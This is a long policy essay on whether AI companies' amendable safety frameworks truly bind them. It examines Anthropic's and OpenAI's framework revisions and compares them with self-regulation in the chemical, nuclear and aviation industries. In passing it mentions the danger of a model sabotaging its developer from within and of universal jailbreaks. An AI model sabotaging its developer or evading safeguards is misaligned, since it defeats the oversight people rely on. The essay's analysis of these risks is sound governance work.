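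Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that a sovereign is not subject to the civil law, because he can repeal any law that troubles him. He concluded that "he that is bound to himself only, is not bound", a line Schaab quotes in *Binding Oneself*. In 1959 the philosopher Marcus Singer used the same idea to argue that duties to oneself make no sense. If Ann owes Ben a duty, Ben has a right against her, and he can release her by giving up that right. So if Ann owed a duty to herself, she could release herself whenever she liked, and Singer thought that nobody can escape an obligation that way.

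Muñoz, in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself*, replies that being able to release oneself from a rule is different from already being free of it. He takes the point from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who observed that a sovereign's laws apply to the sovereign until he repeals them. A student who can drop a course by signing a form still has to attend until she signs it. On this view, a company that launches a forbidden model and amends its framework a week later has broken its rule, even if it could properly have made the same amendment before the launch.

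The reply leaves the rule with little force, though. Muñoz grants that if a sovereign can repeal a ban on littering at will, the ban gives him no reason not to litter, only a reason not to litter while the ban stands. Schaab cites the philosopher Paul Schofield, who compares someone in this position to a detainee holding the keys to her own handcuffs. If a company could rewrite its framework in an afternoon, it could go ahead with a launch that the framework prohibited, without violating it, by changing the framework first.

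Schaab thinks Muñoz concedes too much. In his example, a painter destroys his masterpiece because his brother mocked it, and later blames himself. Blame makes sense only if the painter had a reason to act differently, and he would have had none if he cancelled his duty to himself by breaking it. Schaab concludes that a duty can give someone a real reason to comply even when he can waive it. If that is right, a company can deserve blame for how it used its power to amend, even when it followed the amendment procedure exactly.

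A published framework is more than a promise to oneself. Philosophers disagree about whether people can owe duties to themselves, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself*, everyone accepts that people can have duties that merely concern themselves. The entry's example is a promise to a friend not to smoke for a week. The duty concerns the smoker's body, but she owes it to the friend, so she can't cancel it alone.

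A safety framework also concerns the company's own conduct, but the company addresses it to outsiders. Gallagher recounts that the major American developers promised world leaders at a 2024 summit in Seoul that they would maintain and follow their frameworks. Some employees may have taken jobs, and some legislators may have held off on legislation, partly because of a framework they had read. A company cannot settle what it owes these people just by revising the framework.

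The company can answer that it never promised a fixed text. Anthropic says it always intended its policy to be "a living document", and anyone who relied on the policy could have found out that it might change. This is a fair answer to people who complain about details, but a weaker one if the company let them believe that a particular part would stay.

### Promises that are worth making and expensive to keep

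In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed why even a sincere planner may abandon a good plan. Their paper *Rules Rather than Discretion* gives the example of a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody built there, so it announces that it will not pay for flood defences. But once people have built houses, its best choice is to protect them. Builders foresee this and build. The government has the same aims and no new information, yet the plan that was best at the start is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. Economists call this time inconsistency.

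A company can expect to gain from promising to hold back a dangerous model, even if it intends to keep the promise. Suppose the promise brings it $30 million worth of goodwill from customers, recruits and legislators. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance that a model will cross the danger threshold before the safeguards are ready, and that the delay would then cost $100 million. The expected cost of keeping the promise is $20 million, which leaves an expected gain of $10 million.

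Now suppose a model does cross the threshold. The company already has the goodwill, so it considers only its future losses. Waiting would cost $100 million, launching in breach of the promise would cost, say, $60 million in lost trust, and amending the promise before the launch would cost $25 million, so the company amends it. If customers and legislators had foreseen this, they would never have offered the goodwill, and the company would have done better with a promise it couldn't amend. If they did not foresee it, the company can expect to make $25 million (30 − 0.2 × 25) from a promise it won't keep, which is more than an honest company makes by keeping one.

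These figures are invented and leave out what the public might lose, but the argument does not depend on the exact amounts. A promise binds a company only to the extent that the cheapest way out is expensive, and when the company controls the text, the cheapest way out is usually to amend it.

Unlike the government in the flood-plain example, real companies also learn things. A company might amend a rule because it has discovered a mistake, or only because the rule has become burdensome to follow. The wording and timing of the amendment may be the same in either case.

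The political theorist Jon Elster made the best-known study of people who limit their own future choices. His model was Ulysses, who had his sailors bind him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Elster at first thought that constitutions worked like this. By *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he had come to think that people who write constitutions mostly want to bind others, such as their opponents or successors.

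Executives who adopt a safety framework bind both their staff and themselves. Staff have no power to amend the framework, and binding them seems to work. Anthropic credits its policy with making teams treat safeguards as requirements for launching a model, and with pushing them to develop better filters against chemical and biological weapons. The executives bind themselves more loosely. Ulysses told his crew to ignore him if he begged for release, but Anthropic's board, the closest equivalent to that crew, can approve amendments the executives propose.

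### Four shortfalls and a longer deadline

When Anthropic published the second version of its policy, on October 15, 2024, it also reviewed how well it had followed the first. It reported four shortfalls, including the late evaluations.

| What Anthropic had failed to do | Its explanation | Its remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Finish its latest evaluations within three months; they took three days longer | The extra days let staff draw out the model's abilities more fully | Clarified the interval and lengthened it to six months |
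| Test autonomy with the placeholder tasks named in the policy, or amend the policy before replacing them | The new tasks were a better test, and it was unclear whether the policy required an amendment | Removed the ambiguity and said it would clarify such points proactively in future |
| Use some basic techniques in some tests, such as having the model reason step by step, or sampling several answers and keeping the best | The risk of badly underestimating the model was low | Began to track such gaps systematically |
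| Design the tests in one domain to establish a safety margin covering a sixfold increase in scale | No available method could support confident predictions of that kind, so staff relied on observation and rough forecasts | Replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates |

Anthropic found that all four had posed minimal risk. It concluded that its policy needed more flexibility and that the company needed a better way to track compliance.

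Anthropic published this voluntarily, and outsiders would have had little chance of discovering most of it. The finding of minimal risk is easy to believe for a three-day delay, but harder to assess for the missing techniques, which are among the easiest ways to raise a model's score. Staff who had not tried the techniques could only guess how much they would have raised it.

Anthropic's response to missing its evaluation deadline by three days was strange. It extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, when one extra week would have covered the delay. Anthropic says in the policy's changelog that the short cycle had forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing, a reason that has little to do with the three days. That may well be true. The new policy also required an assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power (a measure that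 counts better software as well as more hardware), so a fast-improving model might not have to wait six months. Still, Anthropic could have kept a brief check every three months and added a full one every six.

The other changes to the text also gave Anthropic's staff more discretion, though not always at the expense of safety. Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance, but its staff then had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold, which may be harder than running a listed test.

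### Insiders and the security standard

Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a stricter set of protections meant to prevent misuse of a model and theft of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the requirement to prevent theft. Until then, the only insiders the standard did not have to stop were those who were both highly sophisticated and compromised by a state. After the change, it did not have to stop insiders who met either condition, such as a highly skilled engineer acting for his own profit or a less skilled employee working for a foreign intelligence service.

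Eight days later, on May 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3 for the first time.

Anthropic defended the change by describing the dangers the standard was supposed to address. For chemical and biological weapons, it worried that many people would get access to an unguarded model. It thought this more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, one that works on almost any request, than through theft. It argued that few employees could steal the weights, so this group made little difference to the overall risk. For automated research, it mainly feared that a model would sabotage the company from within, which doesn't require theft.

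These arguments are reasonable, although a single theft could put an unguarded model in many hands if the thief published it. But they were all equally true on March 31, when Anthropic revised the same policy and left the security standard alone. Perhaps the staff who were preparing to certify the protections read the old wording closely for the first time and realised how much it demanded. That would innocently explain the timing, but it would also mean that the company discovered its rule was too strict only when it had to meet it. Anthropic does not say in the changelog whether it could have met the wider standard that month.

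### The end of the commitment to pause

Version 3.0, Anthropic's rewrite of February 24, 2026, went much further. Anthropic had previously described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, explains that this implied a pause if the safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0 dropped the commitment and moved Anthropic's most demanding safeguards, including security strong enough to stop hackers working for a foreign state, into the recommendations for the whole industry.

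Anthropic's main argument was that if it stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose the ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic also admitted that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing did not prove that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial had not settled the matter, partly because such trials take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they end. This uncertainty made it hard to persuade governments or competitors to act, and American politics had meanwhile turned towards competitiveness and growth.

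Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has defended it at length. He argues that the old thresholds created pressure to deny a model's abilities, and that a commitment works best when its target is ambitious but achievable. He thinks the promise to make models resistant to jailbreaks had such a target, and people across the company worked together to meet it. But he saw no way to protect the weights from the best-resourced states in time without halting development, possibly for years. He also thinks that a company that paused alone today would look alarmist and encourage its competitors. In his view, a voluntary pause was never a main purpose of such policies, which he hoped would lead to regulation that applied to everyone.

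Many people, however, had thought that the old policy bound Anthropic unconditionally, and Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for that impression. They object that a conditional promise is different from an unconditional one, and that Anthropic could have published the conditional one in 2023 if that was what it meant. Some of them say that people chose careers because of the commitment. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic let people believe the pause was binding without correcting them. Gallagher recalls that two critics, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, had predicted in July 2024 that such policies would "easily be discarded once they become inconvenient".

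Anthropic can reply that its earlier policies already contained exceptions. The first allowed it to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second included a much broader exception in a footnote, under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. So by late 2024 the commitment to pause was already conditional. But most readers do not look in a footnote for the limits of a company's central promise, and Anthropic had made no special effort to point them out.

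Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first and then warmed to it. They believe that losing the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may copy the retreat without copying the new reporting. They also think Anthropic could have promised more unilaterally, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys very capable models. But Anthropic kept all its existing protections, and no other company explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they conclude that a company does better to be honest about its limits than to retain a commitment it won't honour.

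Williams and Freund's conclusion is reasonable if Anthropic could only choose between keeping an empty promise and honestly dropping it, but it is less satisfying to anyone who thinks the promise still had some force. A company that has publicly promised to pause must at least explain itself when it doesn't, and Williams and Freund acknowledge that a report admitting to unacceptable risk would not cause the same alarm. Anthropic can still pause without the commitment, and in November 2026 it did pause the general release of new advanced models. But outsiders can now only ask for a pause, when under the old policy they could have argued that one was due.

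The timing was tighter than Anthropic suggested when it wrote that it was restructuring the policy before reaching the higher levels. One of the old thresholds was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Crossing it would have obliged Anthropic to make a positive case that it had dealt with the dangers of misaligned models. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult". Version 3.0 removed the threshold and kept only a higher one, which the company clarified in April. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 on February 10, before the threshold required it to do anything.

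### Clauses that depend on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception to its Preparedness Framework that allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed, and it must judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

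One clear advantage of such a clause over an amendment in launch week is that OpenAI set the conditions before it knew which rival or model would be involved, so it can't tailor them to the case. But OpenAI also decides whether the conditions are met, and it would have to do so with limited knowledge of the other company's safeguards.

The requirement to keep safeguards stronger than the rival's also protects less than it seems to. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 10 on some scale and a careless competitor releases a similar model with safeguards at 3. OpenAI could drop to 4 and still comply, provided it judged that this added little to the total danger. That judgment gets easier as the competitor's model does more harm, because another unsafe model then adds proportionately less to the total. If every company had such a clause, they could all lower their safeguards nearly to the level of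 the least careful developer.

Anthropic's version 3.0 also has conditions that work in the opposite direction. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its close competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its safeguards match or exceed theirs. If one competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will try hard to match it, though not necessarily by delaying. These promises could raise standards, but the first applies only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead, and the second requires evidence about every close competitor. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a condition is met.

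WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), a public-radio item that NPR stations also carried, brought the retreat to a general audience in July 2026. The study was the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, gave seven outside experts evidence on nine companies, covering 37 indicators in six areas. It gathered the evidence up to June 3, mostly from public documents, and five of the companies also answered its survey. The experts graded each company in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their letter grades. No company scored above C+ overall.

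According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause if their models approached a danger threshold. Only five of the nine companies publish a safety framework, and these four are among them. One reviewer wrote that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. Another complained that none of the developers need apply their rules strictly when competitors do not apply similar ones.

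"Study finds" overstates the evidence in this part of the index, which reports the reviewers' expert judgment of the frameworks. No one published a count of clauses added and removed, which would have let readers check the claim for each company. The reviewers were also not neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on AI risk and that several panellists share its concerns. Still, Anthropic and OpenAI have published the relevant changes themselves, so the basic claim about those two companies does not rest on the panel's opinion. WBUR said the companies had "quietly" backed away, which does not describe Anthropic well, since it announced the rewrite in a long post explaining its reasons.

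### How researchers caught undeclared changes in clinical trials

Medicine has a better method for finding changes that nobody announced. Before a clinical trial begins, the researchers are supposed to register the outcomes they will measure, such as deaths within a year. This stops them from picking the most flattering results afterwards. If a drug does nothing and a team measures 20 unrelated outcomes, there is about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one will look statistically significant at the 5% level by luck, and a team free to choose its outcome at the end could report that one.

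Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked whether researchers kept to their registered outcomes. They examined all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. For each trial, they compared the published article, outcome by outcome, with the last protocol or registry entry from before the trial began. A second researcher checked the work and a senior academic repeated it. The process took up to seven hours per trial.

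| What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Registered main outcomes that the article reported correctly | 76% |
| Registered secondary outcomes that the article reported correctly | 55% |
| New outcomes added without saying so | 365, or 5.4 per trial |
| New outcomes that the article declared as new | 14% |
| Trials with discrepancies that called for a correction | 58 of 67 (87%) |
| Correction letters that the journals published | 23 of 58 (40%) |

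All five journals had endorsed a reporting standard that forbids undeclared changes. Two of them, the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA*, rejected every letter. The *New England Journal* told the researchers that it used its own judgment about which outcomes to report. So most of the discrepancies they found went uncorrected, even though the evidence was simple and public.

Goldacre and colleagues counted a switched outcome as correctly reported if the article declared the switch, because there are often good reasons to switch. They did not try to judge those reasons. They also followed this rule themselves, disclosing that they had added two measures late in the project.

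Anyone could apply the same method to safety frameworks by saving a dated copy of each version, listing the specific promises in force when a company started testing a model, and comparing that list with what the company reported at release. One of Anthropic's shortfalls in 2024 was replacing the autonomy tasks named in its policy. This comparison would catch that kind of switch if the company published which tasks it had used. The Midas Project already tracks changes to the frameworks on a public dashboard. Anthropic makes this easier by publishing a marked-up copy with most of its recent versions, though not with version 3.0, which was rewritten so thoroughly that a marked-up copy would have helped little.

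The comparison would be harder than in medicine, because "appropriate safeguards" is much less exact than "deaths within a year". It also would not count against a company that loosened its rules openly. By COMPare's standard, Anthropic reported its rewrite correctly.

### Telling revision from self-excuse

Outsiders judging a declared change need to look at how the company made it, and timing is the most useful clue. Kydland and Prescott's planner abandons the plan when the time comes to carry it out, so a change deserves the most suspicion if the company makes it just before the rule would have required a sacrifice. The date of a change is also harder to misrepresent than the reason for it.

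Whether a company loosens or tightens its rules also matters, but mainly over several revisions. Some rules are too strict, so loosening one does not show whether the company is correcting an honest mistake. But a company that corrects honest mistakes should find that some of its rules were too lax as well.

A company has to disclose a change to its rule before acting on it, because the old rule still applies until it does. The disclosure should be specific enough for a reader to see what the company has given up. The stated reason should rest on something the company has learned since it wrote the rule. If the reason was just as good when it wrote the rule, the company needs to explain why it has only now noticed. It also matters whether anyone who doesn't profit from the change had the power to refuse it.

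Anthropic's revisions of May 2025 and February 2026 come out differently.

| Test | Narrower security standard, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Eight days before the standard first applied to a model | Before most of the affected safeguards were due, but two weeks after Anthropic said one threshold was becoming hard to rule out |
| Direction | Looser | Looser on pausing and future safeguards, unchanged on existing ones, stricter on reporting |
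| Disclosure | Published on the day it took effect, as a minor change to a footnote | Published on the day it took effect, with a long explanation |
| Stated reason | An analysis of the threat that was equally available six weeks earlier | Rivals, politics and ambiguous tests, on all of which Anthropic had learned something since 2023 |
| Approval | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The same |

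The May revision does worse on its timing and the reason given for it, the two tests that matter most here. A company that wanted to excuse itself from a standard it was about to miss would have acted in much the same way, and Anthropic published too little to rule out that motive. The change may still have been harmless, and Anthropic may have been right about insiders.

The February rewrite does better, although it gave up far more. Anthropic gave partly new reasons and stated the main loss plainly. But Williams and Freund point out that it removed radiological and nuclear risks from its categories, and references to cyber operations, without explaining why. Its argument about rivals was also less new than the others, since Anthropic already had competitors when it wrote the first version.

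The tests cover how a company changed its rule and can't establish whether the new rule is good enough. That is why the larger retreat gets the better marks, though this may seem perverse. A developer could abolish all its safeguards and still do well on nearly every line of the table if it gave a year's notice and a candid explanation.

Neither revision gave outsiders any time to object. Anthropic promises to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, so it may publish and apply a change on the same day. The American Constitution has a stricter rule for members of Congress, who face a similar temptation when they set their own pay. Under the Twenty-seventh Amendment, a change to that pay takes effect only after the next election to the House of Representatives.

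A developer could adopt a similar rule that no loosening of its framework applies to a model already in training, or takes effect until 90 days after publication, except in an emergency that it describes publicly. Under that rule, Anthropic could still have narrowed its security standard in May 2025, but it would have had to release Claude Opus 4 under the old standard or wait. To answer Hobbes's objection, the company would also have to apply the delay to any change in the delay itself.

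## What happened when other industries policed themselves

A company that promised to wait 90 days before loosening its framework would still need some reason to obey the old rule in the meantime. It might care about safety, or it might fear what would happen if someone caught it cheating. Economists usually start with the fear. A firm with no other motive will keep a costly rule only when

C < p × L,

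where C is the cost of compliance, p is the chance that outsiders detect a breach, and L is what the firm loses if they do, in fines, customers and staff.

Suppose compliance costs a firm 100, the chance of detection is 20%, and the penalty is 300. The expected loss from a breach is 0.2 × 300 = 60, so the firm breaks the rule and saves 40 on average. If better inspection raises the chance of detection to 60%, the expected loss rises to 180 and the firm complies. If the chance of detection stayed at 20%, the penalty would have to exceed 500 for the firm to comply.

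If the firm instead revises the rule before it acts, it breaks no rule and loses only the goodwill of people who notice that the rule is weaker. If that goodwill is worth 80, the expected loss is 16 when the chance that they notice is 20%, and 48 when it is 60%. Even if everyone notices, the firm loses 80 and saves 100, so no amount of inspection will make it keep its original rule.

The formula leaves out people who would follow a sensible rule even if nobody were watching. Many engineers take pride in doing so, and would be ashamed to explain a shortcut to others in their profession. The owners of closely held firms may also sacrifice returns for wider welfare, as Lenox (2004) notes in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*. Such motives can make weak enforcement sufficient. If the firm in the example valued the extra safety at 50, compliance would in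 effect cost it only 50, and the original 20% chance of losing 300 would be enough to make it comply. The formula also assumes that somebody weighs the odds and decides to cheat, but the managers who kept launching the space shuttle thought they were following procedure.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of every chemical company. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and polls suggested that most people did not distinguish between companies. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, a trade body of about 180 American firms, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to take part.

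*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme as having many rules and hardly any enforcement. A board member of the industry association that ran it called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no levels of performance. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", but each firm chose its own target and could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Each year, firms assessed their own progress and sent the association a report signed by their chief executive, which no outsider had to verify. The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

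In the formula, p was low and L was close to zero, so a firm that cared only about money had no reason to spend any on the codes. But executives met regularly under the programme, and the association hoped they would shame the laggards and share good methods. King and Lenox studied which influence was stronger.

They could do this because American law already required factories to report their toxic emissions to the government. They collected data on 3,606 chemical facilities, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members also improved more slowly than non-members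 on this measure.

The second result is less certain than the first. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. Few firms had joined or left during the period, so this test relied on little data. King and Lenox caution against concluding that Responsible Care made members worse, and are more confident that it did not make them better. Members may also have looked like heavy polluters at the start partly because they reported their emissions more carefully.

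The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the ten years. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members continued at about the same pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have done more to improve firms outside it than its own members, by drawing the attention of campaigners and others to those outside.

### A second look at the same programme

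Membership was voluntary, so differences between members and non-members may reflect which kinds of firms joined rather than the programme's effect. If firms that struggled to cut pollution joined to get help, the programme would look less effective than it was. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) tries to correct for this with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001.

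The economists' method relied partly on the fact that a company joins Responsible Care with all its plants at once. If Dow Chemical faces local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining takes less extra work, because Dow has to do some of it anyway. Its plant in Louisiana is then more likely to end up in the programme for reasons that have nothing to do with Louisiana. The economists used only this kind of variation in membership, which let them separate the programme's effect from the character of the firms that chose to join.

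One study found that plants owned by members of a self-regulation programme emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants outside it. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year, so the increase from membership offset roughly four years of average reductions. The method assumes that cleaner technology at one plant doesn't spread to the company's other plants. That may be wrong, but any spread would probably make members look cleaner, so it is unlikely to explain the result.

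The exact figure is less certain than the direction of the effect. An earlier version of the paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used fewer plants and found no reduction on average, and it found increases of 7–9% in air pollution per employee in only some analyses. Neither version shows the improvement that the programme promised. In separate work, the same economists found that Responsible Care did reduce accidents. A plausible reason is that an explosion, unlike a slow release of toxic chemicals, wrecks the firm's own plant and makes the news, which gives its managers a motive to use what they learn from other members.

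By 2002 the industry was answering such criticism by pointing out that it had replaced the old codes and that a new mandatory security programme included third-party verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005 every participant had to obtain independent certification, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. The pollution studies therefore show how Responsible Care worked while its members graded themselves, the version most like an AI developer's framework.

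### Nuclear operators who inspect each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and in December the companies that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The standard history, Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes INPO as a surprising success for self-regulation. The title refers to the operators' predicament after Three Mile Island, when each knew that the worst-run plant in the country could ruin all the others.

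The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) for its 2011 report to learn whether the oil industry could copy it. There were then 26 utilities running 66 nuclear sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years. Each team had about 20 members. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other utilities for that one visit. The team spent two weeks studying data from the plant and another two on site, where they watched operators handle simulated emergencies. INPO discouraged checklists because it didn't want plants to focus on completing them.

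Once a year INPO's president met privately with the 26 chief executives and told them the grade of every site, from 1 (the best) to 5. About 40% of sites received a 1, and between 10% and 15% received a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it to the others at the meeting. A 5 meant a shutdown, and INPO had not given that grade since the late 1980s.

The grades also affected what a utility paid for insurance, because the industry's mutual insurer could see them and charged the better plants less. The insurer required its customers to belong to INPO or prove that they had equivalent oversight, and none had ever tried to prove it. The Price-Anderson Act, a federal law on liability for nuclear accidents, also tied the operators together. In an opinionated essay, *Why is INPO far more effective than*, Devanney argues that the Act made the operators one another's insurers, so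 a careless company could lose its peers money as well as public support.

Peer pressure still needed help from the government. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees were sleeping on the job. INPO sent letters, held meetings and scheduled more inspections, but the results were not satisfactory. Eventually the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down. When the company submitted a plan to restart, a panel convened by INPO condemned it, and several senior executives lost their jobs. King and Lenox quote Rees's description of the regulator as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" when they explain why INPO succeeded where Responsible Care did not.

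### How good is the evidence for INPO?

The Deepwater Horizon commission credits INPO with helping to produce far fewer emergency shutdowns and large reductions in radiation incidents since the 1980s. But every operator joined, so there were no non-members to compare them with, a problem Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note for concentrated industries in general. The improvement may also be partly due to the NRC, which regulated the same plants throughout, and to the decades of experience operators gained. The statistical case for INPO is therefore weaker than the one against the early Responsible Care, though the account of how INPO's inspectors got results at Peach Bottom makes it plausible that they contributed.

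INPO also failed at least once, which should worry anyone who wants to copy it. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaks had corroded a large cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel, a vital barrier against the release of radiation. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, called this the most serious safety issue at an American nuclear plant since Three Mile Island. The NRC had let the plant postpone its shutdown for a crack inspection. *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* reports a task force's finding that the regulator, the owner and the industry had all failed to follow up on lessons from earlier experience.

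In the mid-1990s the campaign group Public Citizen complained that INPO and the NRC seemed to be reaching different conclusions about the same plants. The NRC compared the two sets of findings on Davis-Besse and replied that they were "in substantial agreement". That agreement was less reassuring because neither inspector was good at noticing what the other missed.

Outsiders find it hard to judge any of this because INPO shares a plant's results only with utility executives and site managers, though it alerts the regulator to serious problems. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has sometimes accused INPO of inspecting without enough scepticism, and has asked whether an industry-funded inspector can be impartial. The auditors in Gujarat who reported false pollution readings had a similar conflict of interest, but each depended on a single factory. All the utilities fund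 INPO together, so no one plant can easily punish it for a bad grade.

### Which promises firms kept

Chemical firms and nuclear utilities differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot show which difference mattered. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) compares many firms under one law, which makes it easier to tell. It covers American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had promised to police themselves under a federal policy that reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations, and the paper examines which of them followed through.

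Facilities were more likely to keep their promises when regulators closely monitored them and their competitors, and less likely to if they had promised under an explicit threat of punishment. Firms with poor compliance records, which most needed to improve, were also less likely to keep their promises.

The finding about surveillance fits the enforcement condition, because frequent inspections raise p. Watching competitors presumably helps because a firm that spends money on compliance has less reason to fear that its rivals are avoiding the expense. The finding about threats is harder to fit, because a threat ought to raise L. Short and Toffel argue that threats can undermine people's own wish to comply. Threats may also bring in reluctant firms that sign up to escape trouble and intend to do no more. Regulators did not threaten firms at random, so these two explanations are difficult to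 separate. Under either one, a promise made under threat is weak evidence of how a firm will behave.

In Short and Toffel's view, self-regulation can make use of a willing firm's better motives, but it can't replace ordinary enforcement. The US Securities and Exchange Commission came close to replacing enforcement in 2004, when it let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Its chairman called the programme "fundamentally flawed" and ended it in 2008, after firms such as Bear Stearns had badly misjudged the risk of a fall in house prices.

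### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

Aviation used a mixture of the two systems. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of every new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to approve technical work on its behalf. In 2011 the Deepwater Horizon commission cited this as a good example of industry and government "sharing" experts. The safety record gave that view some support. Between the 1950s and 1991, major accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year to four or five, even though airlines were flying at least ten times as much.

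Two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people on board. In both crashes a flight-control system called MCAS pushed the nose down in response to a faulty reading from a single sensor. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had withheld key information about MCAS during certification (Claims Journal, 2020).

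The longest official account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. They blamed faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, concealment by its managers, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. According to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020), they also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists "conflicted representation" among the main causes in the report, meaning that the authorised employees owed a duty to the FAA but depended on Boeing for their careers.

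There is a good deal of evidence that Boeing pressured these people. House investigators obtained an internal Boeing survey from 2016, when the company was seeking certification for the MAX. In it, 39% of respondents had perceived possible undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The inspector general's later audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, concluded that the way Boeing organised the unit did not ensure that its members were independent enough, and the FAA accepted all 14 of its recommendations. The FAA also brought two cases alleging that Boeing had pressured or interfered with members of the unit, and Boeing settled them for $1.21 million, HSToday reported. Whistleblowers later told the Senate Commerce Committee that the risk of such pressure continued.

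For a company of Boeing's size, $1.21 million is too small to change any decision about a delayed aircraft. Congress seems to have agreed, since it passed a law in 2020 that lets the FAA impose larger penalties on manufacturers that pressure these employees (Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*).

None of the investigations proves that an engineer under less pressure would have caught the flaw in MCAS, and an independent reviewer might also have missed it if Boeing had withheld the same information. The rules were also partly to blame. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The House investigators replied that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the regulations needed repair. An adequacy review should have rejected the 737 MAX even if a compliance review could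 have passed it.

The authorised employees at Boeing had a legal duty to the FAA, which had an office to oversee them. An evaluator at an AI company who judges whether a model has crossed a threshold in the company's own framework normally acts only for the company. If pressure was a problem at Boeing, it is probably at least as big a problem for these evaluators.

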